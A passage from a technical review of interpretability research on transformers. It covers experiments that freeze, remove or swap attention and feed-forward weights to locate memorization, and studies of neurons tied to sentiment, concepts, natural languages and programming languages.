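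The same freedom may help explain why Jin and colleagues saw no pattern in value vectors or in models without rotary encoding. In both cases, the formulas don't tie a direction to a particular dimension, so large components are less likely to appear in the same dimensions across heads.

### Models trained without a query matrix

Karbevski and Mijoski went a step further and removed the query matrices, whereas other experimenters have only frozen queries and keys. Their starting point is another change of basis, this time in the residual stream. If the stream is $x W_Q$ instead of $x$, a layer can use it directly as the query. Multiplying the key matrix by $W_Q^{-1}$ keeps the keys as they were, because

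$$(x W_Q)(W_Q^{-1} W_K) = x W_K$$

and the same works for the values. The rest of the network has to adapt to the new basis. In a standard stack without normalization layers, Karbevski and Mijoski prove that this can remove the query matrix from any one layer exactly, provided that the matrix is invertible and the two embedding matrices are separate. It can't generally do so for every layer at once, because the residual stream carries one basis through all the blocks and each layer would need a different one.

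They then trained 12-layer models with normalization from scratch and replaced every query matrix with the identity. Each head's query was simply a slice of 64 numbers from the layer's 768-number input. The loss on held-out text (lower is better) was:

| Model | Weights outside the embeddings (millions) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.95 | 2.944 |
| Standard, narrower feed-forward layers | 77.88 | 2.955 |
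| Standard, narrower residual stream | 79.73 | 2.956 |
| No query matrices | 77.88 | 2.944 |
| No query matrices, wider feed-forward layers | 84.95 | 2.929 |

Removing the query matrices did not measurably raise the loss, while removing about as many weights elsewhere raised it slightly. Using the saved weights to enlarge the feed-forward layers gave the lowest loss. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new design, because Karbevski and Mijoski searched for good learning rates for it but used the usual ones for the standard models. They also trained each model only once, with about 120 million parameters, and measured loss but did not test factual knowledge, reasoning or the use of context.

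The other weights in these models learned to supply whatever a query matrix normally contributes to prediction. A claim that query matrices hold a certain ability may therefore describe only how one model distributed its abilities among its weights. But deleting the query matrices from a finished model damages it, because its other weights depend on them. When Shao and Wu zeroed the query matrices in 26 blocks of Qwen2.5-32B, the model produced nonsense.

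## Small transformers trained with one part frozen, swapped or removed

Researchers who train a small transformer on data they made up know exactly what there is to store. Meng and colleagues lacked this knowledge when they traced the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. They couldn't know what else the model had learned about Seattle, or from how many texts. Researchers training a small model can also keep part of the network at its random starting values and see what the rest still learns, or save one part's weights and put them back later. But most of these models are tiny and their data are unlike ordinary text, so the results need checking on larger models.

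### A word pair and a rule in one task

After "John gave a book to", the word "the" is a reasonable guess because it often follows "to". If the text has mentioned Mary, "Mary" may be a better guess, but a model can predict it only by using the earlier text. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) introduces an artificial task with the same conflict between a common next word and one that depends on context.

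The vocabulary has 65 characters plus one "noise" token. The characters follow each other about as often as they do in Shakespeare. One character is a trigger. For each sequence, the researchers draw a random answer character. Every time the trigger appears, the next token is the answer half the time and the noise token half the time. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model must predict what follows.

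Suppose the trigger is "q", the noise token is "#" and the answer for one sequence is "m". The sequence contains "qm" and "q#" several times among other characters and ends in "q". A model can store the pair "q#" in its weights because it is the same in every sequence, but it has to get the answer from the text because the answer changes from sequence to sequence.

Chen and colleagues trained a transformer with two blocks on sequences of 256 tokens. It learned to give the noise token a probability of about 0.5, matching the data. Removing the second feed-forward layer raised the answer's probability to about 0.98. The second attention layer attended to answers that followed earlier triggers and largely ignored noise tokens in the same position, so the model got the answer from attention and the noise token from the second feed-forward layer.

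The first feed-forward layer had a different role. Removing it made the model predict the noise token with high probability, so the rule for finding the answer depended on that layer in some way. The location of the pair also varied with the design. When the second feed-forward layer had no nonlinearity, removing either feed-forward layer made the answer more likely, and removing the first increased its probability more.

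Chen and colleagues' decision to keep both embedding matrices at their random starting values also favours the feed-forward layers. Elhage and colleagues found that in an ordinary transformer, the direct path from the embedding to the output embedding can learn pairs like "Barack Obama". With both matrices frozen, this path could not learn such pairs, so a feed-forward or attention layer had to store them.

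### Gradient noise and the order of learning

The model learned the pair first. Within about five training steps, it predicted the noise token with a probability close to 1, and only later did it learn to find the answer. To explain this order, Chen and colleagues analysed a simpler model with one attention layer and one feed-forward matrix, whose outputs add up. All trainable weights start at zero. They calculated how far the noise token's score leads the highest other score after one training step on $m$ sequences. With $N$ ordinary tokens, sequences of length $T$, learning rate $\eta$ and noise probability $\alpha$, and leaving out logarithms, each layer's contribution to that lead is roughly

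$$\text{feed-forward:}\quad \eta\,\alpha \;\pm\; \eta\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

$$\text{attention:}\quad \frac{\eta\,\alpha}{N} \;\pm\; \eta\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\Big(\frac{1}{TN}+\frac{1}{N^2}\Big)} + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

The part after each ± is gradient noise, the random variation from training on a limited number of sequences. The feed-forward matrix can learn the pair from a few sequences, however large the vocabulary. Attention needs a number of sequences proportional to $N$ before its signal stands out from the noise.

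The difference comes from what each layer receives. The feed-forward matrix receives only the last position, which always holds the trigger, so every sequence that ends in the noise token pushes its weights in the same direction. The attention layer starts with equal scores and passes on an average of the whole sequence, in which the trigger is a small part and the rest differs from one sequence to the next.

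Attention learns the pair more slowly partly because of noise, but also because its signal is $N$ times weaker at the same learning rate, even with unlimited data. With $N = 65$ characters, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\eta = 1$, the feed-forward matrix gives the noise token a lead of 0.5 after one step, and attention adds about 0.008.

A second proof shows that once the feed-forward matrix predicts the noise token, the attention scores begin to favour positions just after a trigger, and among those positions they favour answers over noise tokens. The researchers point out that this argument depends on the noise token being rarer than the other tokens, and that a more common one would reverse the result. In English, "the" is far more common than any name, so this part of the theory doesn't explain why attention in a language model would favour "Mary" over "the".

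### When there is no feed-forward layer

When Chen and colleagues trained the same kind of model without feed-forward layers, attention learned to predict the noise token instead. They studied this case with a single matrix that maps each answer to its scores. After training, the matrix stored the noise token in the direction with the smallest nonzero singular value, which is the weakest direction in which it has any effect. When they deleted that direction, the matrix gave the right answers. In the full attention-only transformer, however, deleting weak directions helped only a little, and deleting too many ruined its predictions.

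Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out what each matrix of an attention-only transformer learns first from natural text. The vectors in their model have one number per word in the vocabulary, so each entry of a matrix links two words directly. Their "output matrix" is the output embedding at the end of the model, not the output matrix of an attention head. Their value matrix combines the functions of a head's value and output matrices.

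After $s$ training steps with learning rate $\eta$, and starting from very small weights, the output embedding $U$, the value matrix $V$ and the query-key matrix $W$ are approximately

$$U \approx s\eta\,B \qquad V \approx \binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\Phi^{\top}B^{\top} \qquad W \approx \left(3\binom{s}{4}+2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\,Q$$

The matrices on the right are statistics of the training text:

- $B$ records how often one word comes directly before another, compared with what equal chances would give.
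- $\Phi$ records how often one word appears anywhere earlier in a text that leads up to another.
- $Q$ combines $B$ and $\Phi$ into a measure of which words should attend to which.

The number of steps times the learning rate is small at this stage, so higher powers of this product are much smaller. After ten steps with a learning rate of 1/256, the factors in front of the three statistics are about 0.04, 0.0007 and 0.0000002. The output embedding learns word pairs first, then the value matrix learns associations with earlier words, and the query-key matrix learns last.

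A word in the context passes through the value matrix and the output embedding, which together multiply it by $\Phi^{\top}B^{\top}B$. The factor $\Phi^{\top}$ maps the word to words that tend to come later in such texts, so "river" might give "fish". The product $B^{\top}B$ then spreads the score to words that tend to follow the same words as "fish" does. If "the" and "a big" often come before both "fish" and "boat", the score for "boat" rises too. The model can therefore connect "river" with "boat" even if the two rarely appeared together.

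For texts of 256 tokens, the theorem's guarantee covers at most ten training steps. Im and colleagues report that the learned weights of an attention-based model trained on natural text closely matched the formulas, and continued to do so after the early stage of training. The derivation doesn't show how attention and feed-forward layers would divide the work in a model that had both.

### Training around random weights

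The theories above describe the first steps of training. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, looked at what a model can do at the end if part of it never learns. They compared a standard Llama-style transformer with three variants:

1. One variant keeps its feed-forward matrices at their random starting values.
2. Another keeps its query and key matrices random. Its attention still depends on the text, because the random matrices act on a residual stream that other, trained weights produce.
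3. The last variant replaces the attention scores with a fixed random matrix, so each position mixes in the others with the same weights whatever the text says. Dong and colleagues call it MixiT.

The value matrices and the embeddings are trained in all three. For retrieval, the models received up to 30 pairs of symbols followed by the first symbol of one pair, and had to supply the second. Chained lookup repeats that kind of search. In "adcada", for example, the last "a" leads to the token after the previous "a", which is "d", and the previous "d" is followed by "c". For memorization, the models had to learn 262,144 random associations.

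| Task | Standard | Feed-forward random | Queries and keys random | Attention scores fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained lookup (accuracy, %) | 99.99 | 99.89 | 96.73 | 48.58 |
| Retrieval (accuracy, %) | 100 | 100 | 97.01 | 11.24 |
| Memorization (accuracy, %) | 100 | 19 | 69 | 67 |
| Wikipedia text (log perplexity) | 2.78 | not reported | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text (log perplexity) | 3.05 | not reported | 3.16 | 4.08 |

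To find something in the text, a transformer needs attention that responds to the text but hardly needs trained feed-forward layers. The pattern is nearly the opposite for memorizing random associations. There, random feed-forward layers hurt performance by far the most, and fixed attention scores hurt it only slightly more than random queries and keys.

The frozen parts differ in size, which complicates that comparison. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed half of the trainable weights, while freezing the queries and keys removed only 8%. Per frozen weight, freezing the queries and keys reduced accuracy more than twice as much. Dong and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers are mainly responsible for memorization but that trained attention makes a real contribution.

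Models with random query and key matrices did surprisingly well on retrieval. A two-layer model had formed an induction head, in which a first-layer head attended to the previous token and a second-layer head used that information to find the right pair. The embeddings and earlier layers had evidently learned to produce vectors that the random matrices would match correctly. Karbevski and Mijoski's models without query matrices compensated for their missing weights in a similar way. The random version's accuracy still dropped sooner than the standard model's as the number of pairs grew.

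Dong and colleagues also proved that one block with random queries and keys can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the tokens so far. The proof does not show how many heads this takes or whether training would produce the right weights.

The gap in ordinary text prediction is larger than it looks in logarithms. Random queries and keys raised perplexity from about 21.1 to 23.6 on the web text and from 16.1 to 21.5 on Wikipedia. Without a figure for random feed-forward layers, we can't tell whether those layers or the queries and keys matter more for predicting text.

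Some tasks did not need attention that responds to the text. With fixed attention scores, the models added ten-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and classified 92.6% of restaurant and shop reviews correctly, compared with 98.6% and 90.6% for the standard model. A reviewer's opinion may be clear from the words of the review as a whole, so that a random mixture of them is enough. This is a reason for caution about Jin and colleagues' experiment, which counted film reviews as a test of contextual knowledge, because classifying a long text need not depend on finding anything in particular in it.

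### Putting the old feed-forward weights back

Freezing part of a transformer can't show where an ordinary model stores information. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) therefore trained all the weights and then swapped some of them.

The data were 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, with no grammar or meaning that could help a model guess. The most common sequence appeared twice as often as the second most common and 100 times as often as the hundredth. The models predicted each bit from the bits before it. The swap used models with one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network with three layers of weights.

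The researchers trained each model for 40,000 steps on one set of sequences and saved its weights. They then trained it for another 40,000 steps on a completely new set. By the end, the model knew the new sequences and had forgotten the old ones. The researchers combined the final attention weights with the saved feed-forward weights. Without further training, this hybrid recalled the old sequences with above-chance accuracy.

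The result is good evidence that the old feed-forward weights held information about particular sequences. The new attention weights came from a model that could no longer recall those sequences, so they can't have supplied much of that information alone. Both sets of weights also come from the same model at different times, which avoids the mismatch that can cause problems when combining weights from separately trained models.

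Recall can be above chance and still be poor, though, because guessing gets half the bits right. If the hybrid does worse than the original model, the old attention weights may have held some of the information, or the new attention weights may no longer work well with the old feed-forward weights. Testing the opposite hybrid, with old attention and new feed-forward weights, would help. If it recalled the new sequences about as well as the final model, attention would probably hold little that is specific to either set.

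### What attention passes on

Nguyen and colleagues propose that attention learns a general way to tell sequences apart, and that feed-forward layers store what comes next in each one. To test this, they showed the models 1,000 new sequences at regular points in training and recorded the outputs of both kinds of layer at 25 positions. They then trained probes to identify the sequence from those outputs.

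With 1,000 sequences, guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Probes on the attention outputs passed 80% accuracy early in training and kept improving. Probes on the feed-forward outputs levelled off well below 50% and later got worse. The researchers suggest that a feed-forward layer has to turn the sequence's identity into a prediction of the next bit, which needs much less information.

These probes show that attention outputs identify even sequences the model has never seen in training, but not whether the feed-forward layer uses this information. To test this, the researchers copied the model at many points in training, froze each copy's attention weights and trained only its feed-forward weights on new sequences. The copies learned better when probes could more easily identify sequences from the attention outputs. The copies' learning and the probes' accuracy could both have improved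 for some other reason as training went on, but the pattern is what one would expect if the feed-forward layer relies on the attention outputs to identify sequences.

Most heads attended to particular positions, such as the same few early bits, no matter how much of the sequence they had seen. The feed-forward layer therefore gets similar information at every later position. This works because all the sequences have the same length and start at the same place, unlike phrases in ordinary text.

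This division of labour may also explain why the models got faster at memorizing. After the switch to new data, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after seeing them once. If attention had already learned to tell sequences apart, only the feed-forward weights had to change substantially.

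### How many bits a weight holds

Random data make it possible to measure how much a model stores, because every correct answer beyond chance must come from memory. In the memorization task of Dong and colleagues, each association has one of 512 possible values, which takes 9 bits to specify. The 262,144 associations therefore contain about 2.36 million bits. The researchers multiplied this by the model's accuracy and divided by the number of trainable weights:

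| Part kept random | Accuracy | Trainable weights | Bits per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Feed-forward layers | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |
| Queries and keys | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| Attention scores | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |

The standard model learned every association, so its capacity is at least 2.98. With more data, it might have shown a larger advantage over the other three.

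Nguyen and colleagues found a lower figure. Their one-layer models memorized about 0.005 sequences per parameter, and their 12-layer models memorized about 0.01. At 100 bits per sequence, that is 0.5 bits per parameter for one layer and 1 bit for 12 layers. The earlier estimates that Basareh and colleagues cite were about 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter.

The lower figure is partly due to how the models were trained. The rarest sequences appeared only about 17 times during a one-layer model's training, and the loss was still falling slowly at the end. The models might have stored more with longer training.

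The definition of a memorized sequence also matters. A sequence counts as memorized once the model predicts 90% of its bits correctly. If the ten errors all fall among the first bits, before the model has enough context to identify the sequence, the weights may hold nearly all of the remaining information. If the errors are spread evenly, 90% accuracy on random bits is only about 53 bits of information per sequence. Sequences just below the threshold aren't counted at all, even though the model stores a good deal of information about them.

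These figures describe whole models and don't show which matrices hold the bits. In a separate comparison, Nguyen and colleagues varied the width of the feed-forward layers. Models performed worse when these layers were narrower than the residual stream, but widening them beyond that helped little. Extra feed-forward weights evidently don't add much if attention can't pass them enough information, at least in the 50,000 steps these models trained for.

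### The same questions in pretrained models

Chen and colleagues tested whether language models also store common word pairs in their feed-forward layers. They used Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from many stages of training. They simplified feed-forward matrices in Pythia-1B with LASER, a method from Sharma and colleagues (2023) that keeps only a matrix's strongest directions.

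For the prompt "Madrid is located in", the full model gave "the" a probability of 49.9% and "Spain" 7.9%. After trimming, "the" fell to 2.7% and "Spain" rose to 30.0%. The researchers also tested 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". At step 14,000 of training, the right name was 2.3 times as likely as "the" in the full model and 12.3 times as likely after trimming. Pythia learned in the same order as the toy model, beginning to favour "the" after about ten steps and the right name after about 2,000.

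In the Madrid example, "the" was not a mistake, since the full model went on to write "the north of Spain". Chen and colleagues count "Spain" as reasoning from context because a model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in". Here it counts as parametric knowledge, which the trimmed model kept either in what remained of the feed-forward matrices or elsewhere. The example is therefore not evidence against feed-forward layers storing facts.

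The benefit mostly disappeared on a harder test. The researchers trimmed feed-forward matrices in three larger models and gave them the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, with between one and eight worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | One example | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
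| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Trimming helped every model when the prompt had one or two examples and hurt every model when it had four or eight. If the feed-forward layers mainly interfered with reasoning, trimming them should also have helped with eight examples, the standard setting. These models don't show the toy model's clean separation, where removing a whole layer gave an almost perfect answer.

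In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, and inserted new texts into its data at regular intervals. They trained one version in which only the feed-forward weights could change, another in which only the attention weights could, and a third in which all the weights could. They then gave each model part of an inserted text and counted how many of the following tokens it reproduced exactly.

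When a text appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, the version with frozen attention reproduced 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the fully trained version. When a text appeared once in every 50,000 examples, neither partly frozen version could memorize it. So the attention Pythia had learned from ordinary text was good enough for storing new passages, provided the model saw them often. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that attention was reusable in models trained on random bits.

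Huang and colleagues infer that the feed-forward layers are strictly necessary for this kind of memory. But the comparison is uneven, because the feed-forward layers hold 35% of Pythia-160M's weights and attention only 17%. A fair test would train the same number of weights in each version.

The largest one-layer model could sometimes memorize random bits after a single exposure, but this ability looked much weaker in ordinary language models. Huang and colleagues inserted a text into one batch of 128 examples and continued training Pythia-6.9B. At best, the model reproduced about 12 tokens of a normal text and 5 of a text with its tokens shuffled. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, where a single example would count for even less.

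The difference between normal and shuffled text also shows why random data give an incomplete picture. A language model can predict much of a passage from its knowledge of the language. An otherwise matching copy of Pythia-160M that had never seen the inserted texts could also predict about a quarter of the tokens that the original had memorized.

For the other tokens, Huang and colleagues passed internal states from the model that had seen the texts to the copy that hadn't, to test whether the copy's own layers could turn those states into the memorized tokens. In most attention and feed-forward layers, the copy's weights reproduced more than half of the effect on the next token, so the memorized text relied heavily on general language processing. They reproduced only around 30% in feed-forward layers 1 and 3 and in attention layers 1 and 4. The weights specific to these texts were therefore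 probably in both kinds of layer, even though training the feed-forward layers alone could produce most of the same recall.

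## Neurons that respond to a known concept, such as sentiment or a language

Researchers can also start with a concept, such as positive sentiment or the French language, and search a model for neurons that respond to it. Such a search can support three claims. The first is that researchers can decode from a neuron's activation whether the concept is present. The second is that the neuron is selective, meaning that it responds to nothing else. The third is that the model uses the neuron, so changing its activation changes the output in a way that fits the concept.

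Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. For example, a neuron that fires on all Romance languages would separate French from Chinese perfectly, but it would not be selective for French.

### A unit that followed the sentiment of reviews

The best-known neuron of this kind was in a recurrent network, not a transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained the network only to predict the next byte, in one pass over 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read text one byte at a time and stored information about earlier text in a vector of 4,096 numbers, or units, which it updated after each byte. It had no attention or feed-forward layers.

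The researchers then trained a linear classifier to separate positive from negative reviews, using the vector at the end of each review. On film reviews from IMDB, a threshold on one unit alone classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

Radford and colleagues concluded that this one number held almost everything the network retained about sentiment. The small gap doesn't establish that, because the other units could hold copies of the same information, which would add little to the classifier's accuracy. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found that a classifier without the sentiment unit lost little accuracy and sometimes improved. A classifier that used 100 random units could do better than the sentiment unit alone.

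Removing a unit from the classifier's input doesn't change the network, so that result concerns only what a classifier can decode. To test whether the network uses the unit, Radford and colleagues fixed it at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. The network wrote praise, such as "Best hammock ever!", when the unit was at 1 and complaints when it was at −1, though some of the complaints also contained praise. The training data had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews, which may explain that praise. The unit can change the tone of the text, but the network may not need it, since other units could set the tone if this one were missing.

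The researchers didn't know why sentiment had ended up in a single unit. They suggested that sentiment helps a great deal in predicting reviews, and that the network's gates, which multiply each unit separately, may encourage features to line up with units. Nothing similar encourages features to line up with individual dimensions of a transformer's residual stream. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction in a transformer's activations captures most of the sentiment across a range of tasks, and that intervening on it affects the model's behaviour. A direction can combine many dimensions, so a transformer can represent sentiment without a sentiment neuron.

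### Probes limited to a few neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, measured how many neurons it takes to decode a concept. They trained probes on the activations of one feed-forward layer but let each probe use at most $k$ neurons. Let $a_i$ be the layer's activations on example $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is not. With a logistic loss, the best probe solves

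$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_i \log\!\big(1 + e^{-z_i (w \cdot a_i + b)}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w\|_0 \le k$$

where $\|w\|_0$ is the number of weights in $w$ that are not zero. The researchers varied $k$ from 256 down to 1. If one neuron does as well as 256, the concept may have a neuron of its own. If performance drops steadily as $k$ shrinks, the information is probably spread over many neurons.

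Choosing the neurons is hard because a layer of Pythia-1B has 8,192 of them, and so about 92 billion possible sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept. For small $k$, they then used an exact algorithm to find the best set of $k$ among these. For larger $k$, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated this until $k$ were left.

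They scored probes by precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines the two. Suppose a probe for French picks out 120 tokens, of which 90 are French, and the text contains 100 French tokens. Its precision is 90/120 = 0.75, its recall is 90/100 = 0.90, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.90}{0.75 + 0.90} = 0.82$$

The two parts of the score, recall and precision, are also informative separately. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the concept, or to unrelated things as well, while high precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower. Two neurons in Pythia-6.9B responded to sets of words that don't match any standard grammatical category. One fired on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles, and the other fired on most verbs but not passive ones.

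### Findings by layer and model size

Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 concepts on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, they looked for neurons that responded to 21 compound terms, such as "social security", but not to either word in other combinations. Many single neurons separated these cases almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

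A model can still recognize "social security" by combining several such neurons. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 2 on the term, while any other phrase activates only one of them, at up to 3. Their activations then sum to 6 for "social security" and at most 3 for anything else, so the sum identifies the term even though no single neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated the term almost perfectly from all other observed combinations of tokens. They consider this evidence of superposition. Roughly the first quarter of feed-forward layers also had the large weights and negative biases that superposition should produce.

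The middle layers contained neurons that seemed to respond to a single property of a whole text, such as whether it was French, Go code or a US patent document. One neuron in Pythia-1B fired on the word "return" only in Go, although many programming languages use it. Zeroing such neurons made the model worse at predicting the relevant kind of text but barely affected its predictions on other text. The size of the effect varied greatly. Zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has 43 times as many neurons.

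Larger models used fewer neurons per concept on average, but not for every kind of concept. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to decode from a few neurons as models grew. Parts of speech and compound terms changed little, perhaps because even small models had already learned them. Other concepts may split into narrower ones. For example, a large model could have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet, but no single neuron for all words in capital letters.

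All these models are from 2023 or earlier and belong to one family trained on the same data, so the pattern across layers and model sizes may not hold for other models.

### Good probes and misleading labels

A high score on a probing dataset is weak evidence of selectivity, because the dataset can't include everything a neuron might respond to. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. When Gurnee and colleagues counted all the tokens that activated it, titles made up less than half. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the dataset to affect the score.

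They also looked for neurons that distinguished types of athletes by name. Most responded to anything about a particular sport, but the one for hockey players seemed to respond to Canada.

Even when several neurons predict a concept better than one, the concept need not be in superposition. A model could represent "athlete" with one neuron per sport, or "living female footballer" with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. In both cases, one neuron ($k = 1$) would predict the concept poorly and a few more would predict it well.

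Some evidence suggests that neurons are nevertheless meaningful units. For the compound terms, Gurnee and colleagues used random matrices to mix the neuron activations, then trained one-dimensional probes on the mixtures. The best single neurons did better than the best mixtures.

In one test, single neurons predicted people's occupations and genders, but setting their activations to zero had very little effect on the model's answers about those facts. The neurons may respond to a fact that earlier layers have already supplied, or other neurons may make up for the loss.

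### An entropy score for languages

Most recent work on language neurons uses a simpler measure that needs no probe. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, compared how often each neuron fires in different languages. Let $p_{n,k}$ be the share of tokens in language $k$ on which neuron $n$ fires. Their score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), is

$$\mathrm{LAPE}(n) = -\sum_k p'_{n,k} \log p'_{n,k} \qquad p'_{n,k} = \frac{p_{n,k}}{\sum_j p_{n,j}}$$

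The score is zero for a neuron that fires in only one language and highest for one that fires equally often in all of them. Here are two invented neurons and three languages:

| | French | Spanish | Chinese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, share of tokens | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.04 | |
| Neuron A, rescaled | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Neuron B, share of tokens | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | |
| Neuron B, rescaled | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 1.09 |

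The highest possible score with three languages is $\log 3$, or 1.10, so neuron B is barely language-specific, even though it fires on 1.5 times as many French tokens as Chinese ones. A neuron that fired a hundred times less often than neuron A in every language would also score 0.39, so Tang and colleagues also require a neuron to fire often in at least one language. In LLaMA-2 70B, the minimum is 51.5% of tokens.

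In a gated layer, they count a neuron as firing when its gate's output is positive. This avoids relying on the arbitrary sign of the full activation, but ignores the up vector's contribution to that activation.

The score ranks neurons but doesn't show how many language neurons a model has. Tang and colleagues select the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, so they would find the same number in a model with no language neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) selects between 1% and 5%, and *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that the results depend heavily on the thresholds. A neuron that fires in several languages can also qualify, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out.

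A neuron that responds to a topic can also be mistaken for one that responds to a language. Tang and colleagues computed the score on Wikipedia articles sampled separately for each language, and French Wikipedia may well have more articles about France. If so, a neuron that responds to French towns would look like one that responds to the French language. Gurnee and colleagues used proceedings of the European Parliament, where speakers of all languages discuss similar subjects.

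### Zeroing and raising language neurons

Tang and colleagues applied the score to seven languages. In LLaMA-2 70B, they found about 23,000 language neurons, mostly near the bottom and top of its 80 layers. The second layer had about 7,000, while layers 5–47 had about 100 each. English had only 836, and each other language had about 5,000 to 6,000. They suggest that the lower layers convert each language into a shared representation and the top layers convert it back into words.

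They then zeroed the neurons for one language at a time and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to general questions from 1 to 10. The table shows some of the average grades:

| Neurons zeroed | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
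| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

The grade in each language fell most when that language's own neurons were zeroed, which is good evidence that the model uses them. But language neurons are less selective than their name suggests. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the French grade almost as much as zeroing the French ones did. Zeroing any set of language neurons lowered the grades in every language that Tang and colleagues tested, whereas zeroing random neurons sometimes raised them slightly. Random neurons are a weak control here too, because few of them would come from the layers where language neurons cluster.

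Some of the neurons may respond to a script more than to a language. When the researchers turned off the model's neurons for simplified Chinese, it answered a question about climbing Everest in a mixture of traditional Chinese characters and English. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, which the researchers attribute to the characters the two languages have in common. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which also uses the entropy score, makes the broader claim stated in its title.

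Raising the neurons' activations can also change the language of the model's answers. LLaMA-2 often answers in English when asked a question in another language. When Tang and colleagues raised the neurons for the question's language to their average activation in that language, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. The grades for content stayed about the same or improved. The researchers also made the model answer a Spanish question in Chinese by zeroing the Spanish neurons and raising the Chinese ones, although the answer began with the English word "Time". These results are stronger evidence than zeroing alone that the model uses these neurons, because general damage wouldn't produce fluent text in a chosen language.

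### Neurons for programming languages

The entropy score works less well for code. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) used it to find neurons for C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript in Llama-3.1-8B. They zeroed each set and had the model write short programs, counting a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts passed all the tests. Zeroing the "JavaScript neurons" raised the share of JavaScript problems solved from 40.9% to 47.1%. Zeroing the Python neurons lowered the JavaScript score much more than the Python score. Programming languages share so many words and constructs that a neuron's firing rate may reveal little about its role in any one of them.

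Yin and colleagues therefore developed a score that includes an estimate of each neuron's effect. For neuron $n$ and language $L$, it is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(n, L) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in D_L}\Big[\,|a_n(s)| \cdot \Big|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(s)}{\partial a_n(s)}\Big|\,\Big]$$

where $D_L$ is a set of programs in that language, $a_n(s)$ is the neuron's activation on program $s$ and $\mathcal{L}(s)$ is the model's loss on it. An activation of 2 with a gradient of 0.1 gives 0.2, roughly the change in loss from zeroing the neuron. To count as specific to a language, a neuron must score at least 1.5 times as high there as in any other.

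The table shows the percentage of problems Llama-3.1-8B solved in the language whose neurons the researchers zeroed. The last column gives the result of zeroing the same number of random neurons.

| Language | Neurons zeroed | Before | After | After random zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6 | 6.7 | 31.1 |
| Java | 1,008 | 49.4 | 27.4 | 51.2 |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
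| Go | 315 | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9 | 23.2 | 40.2 |

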